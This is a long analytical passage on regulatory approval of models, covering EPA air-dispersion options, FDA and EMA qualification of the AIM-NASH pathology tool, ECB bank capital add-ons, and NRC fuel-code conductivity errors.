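The review of Donlin's case took ten weeks. The office now aims for four weeks, according to its operating plan, EPA's *Model Clearinghouse* (2016). A request for Schiller Station, a New Hampshire power station, took about three weeks in April 2016. The regional reviewer cited the Donlin decision, which was easy to find because the Clearinghouse publishes each request and reply.

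The evidence for Schiller was weaker. Under the standard method, the highest sulfur dioxide estimate was 100.6 micrograms per cubic metre, on a hill 16 kilometres away. With the correction, estimates there fell to 41.0 or less, and the highest estimate anywhere was 54.1, within a kilometre of the plant. But no available study had tested the correction on hills that far from a chimney. The reviewer called this a "data gap" and recommended approval anyway, partly because better predictions at short distances "may translate" into better ones further away. EPA (2016) agreed that the justification was well reasoned. As with CMS5 at high burnup, the decision allowed a method to be used beyond the range in which it had been validated.

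The Clearinghouse doesn't deal directly with companies about their cases, so that it can act as an independent second reviewer. It is less independent of AERMOD's developers, because it belongs to the EPA group that plans changes to the model.

### What the EPA changed before adopting the correction

In July 2015, before the Donlin decision, the EPA had proposed to make ADJ_U\* a regulatory option. Most commenters approved, but one submitted results from a field study at Tracy, where researchers had released a tracer gas from a tall chimney near hills and measured it with 106 monitors. With ADJ_U\*, AERMOD's estimates were too low by almost a factor of two.

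The EPA confirmed the result and repeated the calculation with less detailed weather data. EPA (2017) reported the outcome in the final rule:

| Weather data for Tracy | Standard method | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full measurements, including turbulence | Good agreement | About 40 percent too low |
| No measured profiles of temperature or turbulence, as with airport data | About 4 times too high | Very good agreement |

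The correction therefore helps when turbulence data are missing but does harm when they are present. The EPA attributed the harm to the combined influence of the correction and the turbulence data. Measured turbulence probably already supplies most of what the correction adds, so using both would correct the same error twice. The agency found a bias in the same direction in data from a 1972 study at Idaho Falls.

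The EPA adopted the correction in January 2017, but not for use with measured turbulence. Modellers may use it with airport data, on-site data without turbulence measurements, or output from weather models. This condition is easy to check, because a reviewer only has to see which measurements are in the input file.

A company with unusually good weather data can't use the correction unless it leaves some of the data out, as Donlin did. At Tracy, AERMOD worked well with the full data and no correction, and also with the reduced data and the correction. At other sites the two approaches might give different estimates, and an applicant could run both and submit the lower one.

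EPA staff already had suspicions before the comment, since Donlin had agreed by September 2015 to leave out its turbulence data. But the two 2016 approvals didn't include a detailed diagnosis, and the EPA made one only when it had to answer the comment. The exchange also put the test results on the public record, whereas the NRC and Studsvik discussed the 8 percent limit on CMS5 in a closed meeting.

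### The LOWWIND options move back a class

The EPA also proposed in 2015 to adopt LOWWIND3, which changed how AERMOD itself handles light winds. AERMOD sets a minimum of 0.2 metres per second for σ, the sideways turbulence of the wind. LOWWIND3 raised this minimum to 0.3. On the centreline of a simple plume, concentration is inversely proportional to the plume's width, so if the width increased in the same proportion as σ, the estimate would fall by a third.

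The higher minimum also affects meander, the slow swing of a plume from side to side. AERMOD calculates one concentration for a plume with a steady direction and another for a plume that is equally likely to go in any direction. It then combines them:

concentration = (1 − *f*) × steady plume + *f* × random plume

Close to the source, *f* is 2σ² divided by the square of the wind speed. For a wind of 0.6 metres per second, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases *f* from 22 to 50 percent. This increase lowers the estimate again directly downwind, where the steady plume gives a much higher figure. LOWWIND3 also changed the treatment of meander in other ways, such as removing the part of the plume that spreads upwind.

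The EPA decided that LOWWIND3 might make estimates too low, either alone or together with ADJ_U\*, and did not adopt it. Fox (2017), the agency's modelling group leader, explained in *EPA White Papers on Planned Updates to AERMOD Modeling System* that the option combined several changes, so it was hard to tell which one was responsible. He planned to replace all three LOWWIND options with one that let users adjust each quantity separately. The NRC similarly divided General Electric's added margin by cause.

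In 2018 the EPA classified the replacement as alpha, and it was still alpha in the 2024 rule, twelve years after the first LOWWIND options appeared. An applicant could ask for case-by-case approval of the old beta options, but the EPA doesn't intend alpha options to be used for any permit.

### The three options adopted in 2024

The 2024 rule promoted every beta option in AERMOD and its weather processor:

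- GRSM, the Generic Reaction Set Method, estimates how much of the nitric oxide in a plume turns into nitrogen dioxide.
- COARE is a set of formulas for turbulence over water, where AERMET's usual formulas for land work less well.
- RLINE represents a road as a source of pollution.

The published reasons are less informative than those for ADJ_U\*. The EPA cites evaluations and peer-reviewed papers for all three, and reports that RLINE's performance has improved since its introduction in 2019. But its explanation of the rule gives no error figures, so readers have to look for them in the supporting documents. GRSM had tended to overpredict beyond about 0.5 to 3 kilometres from a typical chimney, and the EPA revised it in 2022. One commenter couldn't tell from the documents what evaluation showed that the revision worked, so the EPA added an appendix to the technical report.

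The approvals of COARE and RLINE are also limited. An applicant who uses COARE has to consult the EPA's regional office about two effects that the standard version of AERMOD doesn't handle at sea: drilling platforms drag plumes downwards, and plumes can mix down to the ground as they cross the shore. The software can't enforce this condition, because someone has to judge whether either effect matters at the site. RLINE is now a regulatory option for ordinary roads, but an extended version for roads with barriers or in cuttings is still alpha.

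### How long public approval takes

ADJ_U\* became available for testing in December 2012 and took effect as a regulatory option in May 2017, almost four and a half years later. Nearly 22 months of that time came after the proposal. RLINE took more than five years. The NRC's second review of CMS5 took fifteen months, but it only widened an existing approval.

The EPA has responded to concerns about its process mainly by starting public testing earlier. It says the alpha and beta system lets outsiders test a change during development, which should make later rulemaking better informed and more timely. By its account, before 2018 the public first saw changes when they were proposed and had a month or two to comment. That account overstates the difference, because Wayland's 2015 memorandum describes beta options as open to public testing since 2006, and ADJ_U\* had been available for more than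 two years when the EPA proposed it. The larger change in 2018 was to separate experiments from options that were nearly ready.

It isn't clear that the new system is faster. In 2017 the EPA promised "appropriate and timely updates" to the guideline, but the next revision came almost eight years later. AERMOD had no beta options left after the 2024 rule. Until the EPA promotes an alpha option or adds a new beta one, AERMOD offers applicants nothing between the approved method and the experimental options, although they can still propose a different model.

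The 2024 rule took effect on 28 January 2025, according to *U.S. EPA's Guideline on Air Quality Models Published*, a newsletter from the software company Lakes Environmental. Until 29 November 2025, reviewers could still accept modelling plans based on the 2017 version. States that have written an older version into their own regulations have until 7 February 2027 to update them. The EPA expects that in most cases applicants can use the new version in the meantime.

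### From the rule to the permit

Rulemaking records contain the reasons for approving an option but very little about what happens afterwards. They don't show how many permit applications use ADJ_U\* or how often reviewers open the input file to check for a BETA label or turbulence data.

Iowa's environmental agency prepares weather data for modellers, and after the 2017 rule it updated the data to include the friction velocity correction, according to Iowa DNR's *Update to Meteorological Data for Inclusion of New Processor Default*. An applicant who uses the state's files could therefore get the correction without choosing it or knowing much about it. Having the state prepare the files prevents many individual mistakes if it does so properly, but an error in the files would affect every applicant who relied on them.

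The Clearinghouse's database also doesn't fully show how strict the EPA is, because it covers only formal requests. The operating plan encourages regions to contact the Clearinghouse early, partly so that applicants don't spend time on a justification the EPA is unlikely to accept. An applicant who gives up after an informal warning may leave no entry in the database. A high approval rate could therefore mean either that the EPA is lenient or that weak cases rarely reach the formal stage.

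Predictions are also not routinely compared with measurements of the air around the finished plant. The Clearinghouse approved the correction for Donlin on evidence from other sites. Unlike the NRC with General Electric, it did not ask for predictions to be compared with measurements once the mine was running.

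## Medical tools and bank capital models

An approval from the EPA's Model Clearinghouse covers one site, such as Donlin's mine. Drug regulators can approve a measuring tool once for all companies, as long as each company uses it for the same stated purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) call this approval *qualification*. They call the stated purpose the *context of use*, which specifies the question the tool may answer, for which patients, and in which decision. Bank supervisors often let a bank keep using a flawed model, but require it to hold extra capital for the flaw and to fix the model by a set date.

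### Qualification for a context of use

A measurement can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose a blood test for liver scarring is right about 85 percent of the time. A company could reasonably use it to decide whom to invite for a biopsy, because the biopsy would rule out the people the blood test wrongly flagged. Using it to prove that a drug reduces scarring would be riskier, because no later test would correct the errors.

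A developer seeking FDA qualification for a tool submits a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then a full package of data, according to a presentation by Wack. Any drug programme may then use the qualified tool within its context of use, according to Reuters' *US FDA qualifies first AI tool to help speed liver disease drug* (2025). Once the EMA qualifies a tool, its medicines committee can accept the tool's evidence as scientifically valid in later applications, according to VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease*. This is close to the NRC's system of topical reports.

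### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

A company may also build an AI model for a single drug, with no plan for anyone else to use it. The FDA covered such models in January 2025 in draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It isn't clear whether a final version has replaced the draft, which asks a company to take seven steps:

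1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on the model's influence on the decision and on the harm a wrong decision could do.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
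7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

One of the FDA's examples is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every patient stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients, who could go home. The decision would depend on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone. The model's influence and the possible harm are therefore both high, so the company needs strong evidence. If patients also needed a normal laboratory test result to go home, the model would have less influence, and weaker evidence might be enough.

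If a company's model does not pass step seven, the company can test it more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, narrow the context of use, or add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. The last option moves the model towards the supporting role that sensitivity studies have at the NRC.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the draft's framework treats evaluation as support for a particular claim and sets no fixed performance thresholds. One threshold could hardly suit every drug and every decision, but without one a company can't tell in advance whether its model will pass. It has to agree with FDA staff on what performance is sufficient, preferably before it carries out the plan.

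AI agents, which plan their own steps and use other software, need a longer statement of context. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose that the statement also list the permitted data sources, the prohibited actions and the points at which a person must take over. They would rate an agent's risk by what it could plausibly do if its controls failed, as well as by what it is allowed to do. They found that existing guidance covers intended use fairly well but sets no minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy or its access to tools. Several of them work for companies that develop drugs or sell AI hardware, and they tried the framework on only four kinds of task.

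### How PathAI tested AIM-NASH

PathAI's AIM-NASH is the first AI tool that either the EMA or the FDA has qualified for drug development. It scores images of liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The EMA's committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, about twenty months after PathAI's submission, and FDA (2025) announced its own qualification on 8 December.

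Drug trials often compare liver biopsies from before and after treatment. A pathologist scores fat and inflammation each from 0 to 3, ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. Pathologists often disagree. In one of PathAI's tests, pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation score only 45 percent of the time. Many trials therefore use two readers, with a third to settle disagreements.

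According to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the company PathAI trained the software on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, checked it on slides from other trials, and then locked it so that it could no longer learn from new data.

The main study used 1,501 biopsy samples from three drug trials. Panels of experts, with a tiebreaker, supplied the reference scores. Eight other pathologists read the slides unaided, with at least three readings per case, and six more read them with the software's help. About a third of the samples came from a trial of semaglutide, and PathAI had apparently used slides from the same trial to check the software before locking it. Those samples therefore weren't entirely independent of its development, though this probably made little difference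 because PathAI hadn't trained the software on the slides.

PathAI measured agreement with the experts by *weighted kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two readers would agree on 50 percent of slides by chance and actually agree on 70 percent, kappa is 0.4, because they gained 20 of the 50 percentage points available above chance. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

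| Feature | Pathologist unaided | Software alone | Pathologist with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

To meet the target, assisted readings could be at most 0.1 worse than unaided ones, even at the unfavourable end of the 95 percent confidence interval. The assisted readings met it for all four features. They were clearly better than unaided readings for inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest to score consistently, but hardly better for fat and scarring.

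In a trial, one pathologist with the software would replace a panel. EMA reviewers pointed out that outperforming one unaided pathologist doesn't establish that the assisted pathologist is as good as the panel. PathAI responded with an exploratory analysis that combined the unaided readings into a second panel. The assisted readings agreed with the experts slightly less well than the second panel did, but the difference was within 0.1. The reviewers found this reassuring, though it is weaker evidence than a study planned around that question.

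### Where the software missed its targets

PathAI also had three laboratories scan the same slides with the same model of scanner. The software's scores for a slide matched in 85 to 91 percent of comparisons, depending on the feature. This was much higher than the agreement rate between pathologists, but PathAI had aimed to show a rate clearly above 85 percent and did so only for ballooning. The scores were identical when PathAI ran the software five times, so most of the variation probably came from the scanning.

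A second target applied to the coloured overlays that show pathologists where to look. The overlays narrowly missed this target for ballooned cells, and the EMA acknowledged that the study had formally failed. It still accepted the result because ballooning is notoriously hard to judge and the overlays are only an aid.

The third miss was in mild disease. When PathAI combined scarring stages 0 and 1 and compared them with all the other stages, the lower bound of the confidence interval for the difference in kappa was −0.129, below the permitted −0.1. The study contained few mild cases, and less than 1 percent of its samples were at stage 0.

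Assisted readings also put more patients into stages 2 and 3 than unaided readings did, and many MASH trials recruit from this range. They correctly included 9.3 percentage points more of the cases that the experts had placed there, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the cases that the experts had placed elsewhere. A trial that relied on the software might therefore enrol more of the suitable patients but also more unsuitable ones. The EMA couldn't tell whether the errors behind this pattern were due to chance or to the tool itself.

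The EMA included the mildest stages after accepting PathAI's argument that trials enrol few such patients, and its promise to collect more mild cases. It could have excluded those stages, as the NRC excluded enrichments above 8 percent for CMS5. The EMA acknowledged that PathAI's argument is weaker for screening, when trials examine people whose disease may turn out to be too mild for them to enrol.

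Reviewers also looked at completed trials that PathAI had rescored with the software alone. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the software found a statistically significant benefit that the pathologists' scores had not shown. In a trial of resmetirom, rescoring lowered the share of patients with improved activity scores, from 56 to 41 percent on the drug and from 26 to 19 percent on placebo. The EMA found it reassuring that the changes went in both directions.

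PathAI has since advertised the tool as "potentially turning a failed primary endpoint into a successful one". This can be legitimate, because reducing random error in the scores makes a real effect easier to detect. But a company that had both sets of scores could submit the more favorable one, as an owner with several trial codes could at the NRC. To rule this out, the company would have to commit to one scoring method in the trial protocol before anyone scores the slides.

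### What is left to the pathologist

Under the agreed context of use, a single central pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for other disease, and accepts or rejects each score. The FDA likewise holds pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation".

In practice, pathologists have less control than this suggests. A pathologist who would have scored a feature one point differently accepts the software's score. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two points or more. Ballooning is scored from 0 to 2, so this can happen only if one score is 0 and the other is 2. In the main study, the scores differed by one point in 15 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in less than 2 percent.

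An error of one point matters in these trials, because an improvement of one stage in scarring can count as a success. Such errors don't necessarily favour the drug, since they should affect the treated and placebo groups alike if the pathologist doesn't know who received what. But they mean that the pathologist mainly guards against bad slides, unexpected disease and gross mistakes. The table supports this, since adding a pathologist barely changed the software's agreement with the experts.

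The two-point rule is meant to stop pathologists from adjusting every score to their own taste, which would bring back the inconsistency the tool is supposed to remove. The EMA was still concerned that a trial would contain a mixture of scores, mostly from the software but from two people for the rejected slides. It advised companies to plan sensitivity analyses to check whether a drug's effect depends on which kind of score they use for those slides.

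### Excluded uses and new versions

PathAI first asked regulators for broader approval than it received. In the title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* to the FDA, PathAI described the scores as a "surrogate endpoint", meaning a measurement that stands in for patient outcomes, but the FDA qualified the software as an aid to pathologists. PathAI's first proposal to the EMA named no scanner, but the company accepted the agency's wording, which specifies the Aperio AT2.

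The European qualification covers phase 2 and phase 3 trials in MASH. It doesn't cover diagnosing patients outside trials, or using the software to establish that a trial patient has progressed to cirrhosis, which PathAI's study wasn't designed to test. The cirrhosis exclusion appears only in the discussion of the results, over fifty pages into the opinion. The context-of-use statement permits the tool for any primary or secondary outcome based on the biopsy, so someone who read only that statement could easily think cirrhosis was included.

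The EMA's opinion applies only to the locked version, without any major change. The agency has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company that used the tool has to document every later change, including minor ones, in its application to sell the drug. Several drug companies could submit evidence on the same software update, and different reviewers could assess it separately. After a major change, or many small ones, PathAI may need to have the tool qualified again. The NRC's condition on updates to CMS5 is less burdensome because it allows small corrections.

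The accuracy of locked software can still change, because laboratories may change their stains or scanner settings and trials may recruit different patients. PathAI plans to track how often pathologists disagree with the software by one or two points, which could reveal such a change. The European Medicines Agency supported the plan but warned that there is not yet a satisfactory way to manage the decline of AI models over time.

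### How supervisors approve a bank's own model

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the standard rules, each loan has a fixed risk weight, so a €100 loan with a weight of 60 percent counts as €60 of *risk-weighted assets*. The basic requirement is capital worth 8 percent of total risk-weighted assets, before various buffers. With permission, a bank can instead use its own models to estimate the risk of its loans. Lower estimates save the bank money, so supervisors have a reason to check them.

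The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its *Guide to internal models* explains how it interprets the EU rules on these models. As in the heated rod example, a bank must first correct its estimates for known errors, then add a margin of conservatism for remaining uncertainty, such as from missing data or a small sample.

If supervisors find further defects, they can refuse permission or grant it with restrictions. They can limit the model to certain loans, increase the capital figure it produces, and require the bank to fix named defects by a deadline. Under EU law, a bank that no longer meets the requirements must either show that the effect is immaterial or agree a plan and a date for complying again. If the bank seems unlikely to meet that date, the supervisor must withdraw the permission or restrict it to the parts of the business that comply.

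The long-standing rule for models of trading losses sets in advance how much more capital a bank must hold if its model proves inaccurate. The model predicts a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100, or two or three times in 250 trading days. The bank multiplies this figure by at least 3 to get its capital requirement. The multiplier rises to 3.4 after five excess losses in 250 days, and to 4 after ten or more. It falls again as those losses drop out of the 250-day window. The rule thus defines both the added margin and the conditions for lifting it numerically, and each trading day provides new evidence. Models of loan defaults are much harder to test, because a serious recession may come only once in ten or twenty years.

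### A worked capital add-on

Suppose a bank's model estimates its risk-weighted assets at €6 billion, so the bank needs €480 million of capital. The supervisor finds that the model's data leave out a year with many defaults. It adds 10 percent to the model's figure and gives the bank 18 months to fix the model. Risk-weighted assets rise to €6.6 billion, and the capital requirement rises by €48 million to €528 million.

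If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the add-on costs about €3.8 million a year. A €5 million repair would then pay for itself in about 16 months, which gives the bank a reason to make it promptly. With an add-on of 2 percent, the annual cost would be less than €0.8 million, and the repair would take six and a half years to pay for itself.

The deadline also matters because, without it, the bank could be better off keeping the add-on and leaving the model uncorrected. Suppose the bank suspects that including the missing year would give risk-weighted assets of €7 billion. With the corrected model, it would need €560 million of capital, €32 million more than with the add-on.

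In a review that ran from 2016 to 2021, the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,000 findings. It concluded that the banks could keep using their models if they dealt with the defects. According to the ECB's 2021 report, the review raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models it examined by about 12 percent, or €275 billion. At a capital ratio of 8 percent, that increase requires €22 billion of capital. The models had, on the whole, been too optimistic by the ECB's standards, although the total doesn't show how much of the increase came from temporary add-ons and how much from repaired models.

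EU law now also limits the damage a bad model can do. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below a set share of what the simpler standard rules would give, and this share rises in steps to 72.5 percent. This minimum applies only when the bank's own models produce a lower total.

### Limiting the question or pricing the doubt

The EMA handled most of its doubts about AIM-NASH by restricting its use. The tool may score biopsies from one kind of scanner, in trials for one disease, with a pathologist checking. Within those limits, a drug company faces no penalty for using it, and the qualification has no expiry date. A bank supervisor can instead leave a model's permitted use unchanged and adjust its result, much as the NRC did when it tightened General Electric's safety limit. But the NRC set no date for removing that added margin.

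An add-on works for banks because capital is measured in euros and a bank can hold more of it. If a model's estimate is 10 percent too low, holding 10 percent more capital roughly makes up for it. Biopsy scores can't be corrected so simply, because adding a point to every scarring score would not change the difference between the treated and placebo groups or reduce random errors. A regulator could require larger trials to make up for noisy scores, but that wouldn't help if the software misread one kind of tissue. It makes more sense to restrict the tool to uses that have been tested.

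The two fields also differ in what outsiders can see. The EMA published 71 pages on AIM-NASH, including the targets the tool missed. Bank supervisors have to keep most of what they learn about individual banks secret and generally publish findings only as totals. News of a serious defect could frighten depositors, and banks might be less candid if their answers became public. But the secrecy means outsiders usually can't see what was wrong with a particular model, how the supervisor chose the add-on, or whether the bank met its deadline. The ECB's totals show that it finds many defects and that they matter, but not whether a typical add-on is too large or too small for the defect it covers.

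## Errors, misuse and delay in approved methods

Bank supervisors mostly publish only totals for the defects they find. American reactor owners, by contrast, must report errors in their emergency cooling calculations for each plant and estimate how much each error changed the result. These reports show how a method can go wrong after a regulator has approved it, and how long it can take to fix.

### The duty to report an error

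Section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F. It also requires a reactor owner who changes an approved loss-of-coolant model, or discovers an error in the model or in how someone applied it, to estimate the effect on the peak cladding temperature. The required response depends on the size of that effect.

| Effect of the change or error | What the owner must do |
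|---|---|
| Any effect on the calculated temperature | Report it, with the estimated effect, at least once a year |
| More than 50 °F | Report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action |
| The corrected result breaks one of the legal limits | Treat it as a reportable event and propose immediate steps to comply |

Small errors also add up, even when they are in opposite directions. Suppose one correction raises the calculated temperature by 30 °F and a later one lowers it by 25 °F. The net change is only 5 °F, but under the rule the sizes of the two changes add up to 55 °F, so the owner has 30 days to report. This makes sense because two large corrections are a sign that the model needs attention, even if they offset each other.

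The 50-degree threshold applies to the change in the calculated temperature, regardless of how close the plant is to the limit. If correcting an error raises the result from 1,500 to 1,560 °F, the error is significant even though the plant still has plenty of margin. A correction from 2,190 to 2,205 °F is below the threshold, but the plant no longer complies.

Part 21 of the regulations separately requires companies that sell the codes to report errors that matter for safety. Chris Jackson, an NRC manager, told the agency's advisory committee in February 2013 that people interpret the key terms, including "error", differently. The transcript of that meeting, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), is also the fullest public account of the largest failure of this kind.

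### Old fuel conducts heat less well

Reactor fuel consists of ceramic pellets of uranium dioxide stacked inside metal cladding. As radiation damages the pellets and fission products build up inside them, the pellets gradually conduct heat less well. Several of the approved fuel codes left this out and calculated the same conductivity for a pellet near the end of its life as for a new one at the same temperature.

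A drop in conductivity can make the centre of a pellet much hotter. If a solid pellet produces heat evenly, the temperature difference between its centre and its surface is the power per metre of rod divided by 4π times the conductivity. In a hypothetical rod that produces 20,000 watts per metre, with a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree, the centre is about 530 °C hotter than the surface. If the conductivity falls by a quarter, the difference rises to about 707 °C.

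A code that misses the fall therefore predicts fuel that is too cool. The error carries over into the loss-of-coolant calculation, because much of the heat stored in the fuel when the pipe breaks goes into the cladding. The error also affects the calculated stress on the cladding and the width of the gap between pellet and cladding.

Paul Clifford of the NRC staff explained that the test data on conductivity were inconclusive when the agency approved these codes. Better data came from Halden, a research reactor in Norway, where technicians drilled out the end pellets of test rods and put thermometers inside. Before 1990 the most heavily used of these rods had reached a burnup of about 40 gigawatt-days per metric ton, but the NRC later allowed plants to reach 62. By the mid-1990s, according to the NRC, power reactors were reaching burnups twice as high as anyone had expected when the agency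 wrote its loss-of-coolant rules.

### Why the codes still seemed accurate

Sam Armijo, a member of the advisory committee, asked why this mattered if developers had fitted the codes to measurements on high-burnup fuel. The measurements should already have included the effect, whether or not the developers knew about it.

Clifford answered that they included it in the wrong place. Some of the gas that fission produces escapes from the pellets and raises the pressure inside the rod. Developers had plenty of data on this gas because technicians can measure it by puncturing a used rod. Hotter fuel releases more gas, so codes that underestimated the fuel's temperature would also have underestimated the gas released. Developers compensated by assuming that gas moved through the pellets more easily than it did.

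The gas predictions then matched the measurements, even though the predicted fuel temperatures were still too low. NRC reviewers look for cancelling errors like this one, but they couldn't check the temperatures at high burnup because nobody had the measurements. When developers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory corrected the conductivity in FRAPCON, the code the NRC uses to check vendors' results, they also had to refit the gas model, which they had tuned to the old temperatures.

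### From the first evidence to the first warning

Researchers learned about the effect long before the NRC acted on it. In 1992 Lucuta and colleagues reported that the conductivity of fresh fuel doped with imitation fission products fell as the simulated burnup increased. The laboratory added a model based on this work to FRAPCON in 1997. Later measurements on fuel from irradiation tests showed a larger fall, and the laboratory revised the model in 2003.

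GE-Hitachi told the NRC that it had been evaluating the problem since late 2006. The NRC warned the whole industry in Information Notice 2009-23, dated 8 October 2009. By then, the code the NRC used for its own checks had included some version of the effect for twelve years.

The delay is hard to excuse by a lack of knowledge, though the early evidence was weaker than it looks now. The 1992 samples had never been in a reactor, and the model based on them understated the problem. But plants were already using fuel at burnups for which the approved codes had no supporting temperature data. That alone was a reason to ask the vendors to compare their codes with the Halden data.

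### How far the temperatures moved

In December 2011 Westinghouse told the NRC that including an effect left out of one power plant's analysis could raise the peak cladding temperature by more than 100 °F, over twice the threshold for a significant error. On 13 December the agency issued Information Notice 2011-21 on "realistic" emergency cooling models (NRC, *Information Notices*, 2011).

A realistic model estimates the most likely result and adds an allowance for uncertainty. The older alternative uses features prescribed in Appendix K of the regulations. According to a 1988 Federal Register notice, those methods gave much higher cladding temperatures than a real accident would. That excess can offset an undetected error. A realistic model has less margin for such errors because its allowance covers only the uncertainties its developers thought of.

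On 17 February 2012, without waiting for a new code, the NRC announced that it had demanded analyses from the owners of eleven reactors, including both units at Beaver Valley, Catawba, Cook and McGuire. All eleven used the Westinghouse models, and their reported peak temperatures were above 2,000 °F, so a correction could bring those temperatures close to the limit or past it. The owners had until 19 March to reply. If their answers didn't show that they met the regulations, the staff would recommend restrictions on operating the reactors.

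Another 23 plants received copies for information. The owner of Watts Bar Unit 1, for example, used the same family of methods but had reported a temperature below 2,000 °F, according to an NRC email. Prioritizing plants by how close their reported temperatures were to the limit was sensible, but everyone knew by then that those temperatures might be too low.

IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants to Check Their Computer Models* reported that Westinghouse told the public not to worry. It also reported that some reactors might have to run at lower temperatures and produce less power.

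AREVA, another supplier, had a similar defect in its codes TACO3 and GDTACO. It reported that correcting them raised the calculated temperature above 2,200 °F at plants including Oconee, Arkansas Nuclear One and Three Mile Island. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert hosts the text of the report on its website as *ECCS Computer Codes wrong for Davis Besse and TMI and Oconee*. Because the corrected calculations exceeded the limit, the plants' owners could no longer use them to show compliance, though this doesn't mean that the fuel would have failed in an accident.

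By February 2013 the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports about the problem. The estimated effects ranged from nothing to 200 or 300 degrees. Vendors had checked each of their calculations and found that some remained conservative despite the error, while others needed a correction factor. The figures for each code were trade secrets, so the NRC discussed them in closed session, and outsiders can't tell which codes were most affected.

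Those 50 or 60 reports mostly describe one omission, repeated in several codes and then in the plants that used them. The drawback of reviewing a shared method only once is that its errors spread to every user.

### Replacing the codes

The repair was slow, and its progress varied by supplier. This was the position that Clifford described in February 2013:

| Supplier and reactor type | State of the correction |
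|---|---|
| General Electric, boiling water reactors | New code, PRIME, fully in use |
| Westinghouse, boiling water reactors | New codes fully in use |
| AREVA, boiling water reactors | Replacement, RODEX4, approved; plants still due to move from RODEX2A |
| AREVA, pressurized water reactors | Plants moving to COPERNIC or applying penalty factors |
| Westinghouse, pressurized water reactors | Waiting for a new code, PAD5, which the company had not yet submitted |

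The NRC hoped to finish reviewing PAD5 in 2015. Several owners had promised new accident analyses between 2015 and 2017, but Ben Parks of the NRC staff warned that they could change those promises, for instance if the new methods weren't ready. In the meantime they relied on estimates of the error's effect. Jackson said that an effect of 20 °F wouldn't justify forcing an owner to act before 2016 or 2017, but that he might do something more drastic about one of 200 °F. The staff also said in their decisions on individual reports that they would look again if another error came up.

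Clifford said that withdrawing approval of the old codes was difficult because plants' licences cite the codes by name and owners use them for every fuel reload. He also mentioned the Backfit Rule as an obstacle.

General Electric's customers could adopt new methods more easily. Their licences refer to a single umbrella document, which the company regularly amends with NRC approval. Once the NRC accepts an amendment, owners can use the new method without requesting a licence change. Two committee members thought that other owners kept their old methods as a business decision. The NRC staff had begun asking vendors who submitted a replacement code to include a plan for retiring the old one.

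### An error inside the permitted range

Clifford blamed the problem on the continued use of old codes "well beyond their range of applicability". The NRC had permitted that use. He said one lesson might be that the agency should not have allowed burnups up to 62 when it had data only up to 40.

An inspector who compared the plants' calculations with their written conditions would therefore probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the limit itself. Conditions protect against the errors that reviewers have thought of, and an owner can meet every condition and still rely on a prediction that no one has tested.

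The case is also relevant to the NRC's 2026 decision to approve CMS5 somewhat beyond its burnup measurements because the staff knew of no specific problem there. Reviewers of the old fuel codes could have given the same reason, which is weak evidence when few people have looked for problems. An error like this one would be easier to notice in CMS5, because the gap between its measurements and its approved range is much smaller and owners keep comparing its predictions with their reactors.

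The conductivity reports reveal little about misuse by a single plant. An owner who chose the wrong option, or ran a code outside a written condition, would also have to report the effect under section 50.46, since the duty covers errors in applying a model. Someone has to compare the calculation file with the conditions to find that kind of error, and no new measurement from a research reactor will prompt this check.

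### Errors that no one has measured

Temperature measurements inside fuel at the Halden reactor revealed the conductivity effect missing from the codes. Ken Geelhood, who presented FRAPCON to the committee, said that such measurements were impossible anywhere else. Without them, the codes would still have matched the gas measurements, and the error might have gone unnoticed.

Some quantities in the same codes have had no such test. Geelhood said that no one had measured how much used fuel expands when it heats up, so FRAPCON relies on data from fresh fuel. He thought this was acceptable because theory gives little reason to expect a change and the code predicts the stretching of the cladding fairly well in tests where the power rises quickly. The code's success in those tests is indirect evidence, as was the old codes' success at predicting gas.

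Error reports can't supply a failure rate, because the number of reports depends on how hard people look and which instruments exist, and undiscovered errors aren't counted. A rate would also need a denominator, such as the number of approved methods in use or the number of calculations owners make with them. The conductivity case shows that a serious error can survive in several approved methods for well over a decade, but it doesn't show what share of approved methods have such errors.

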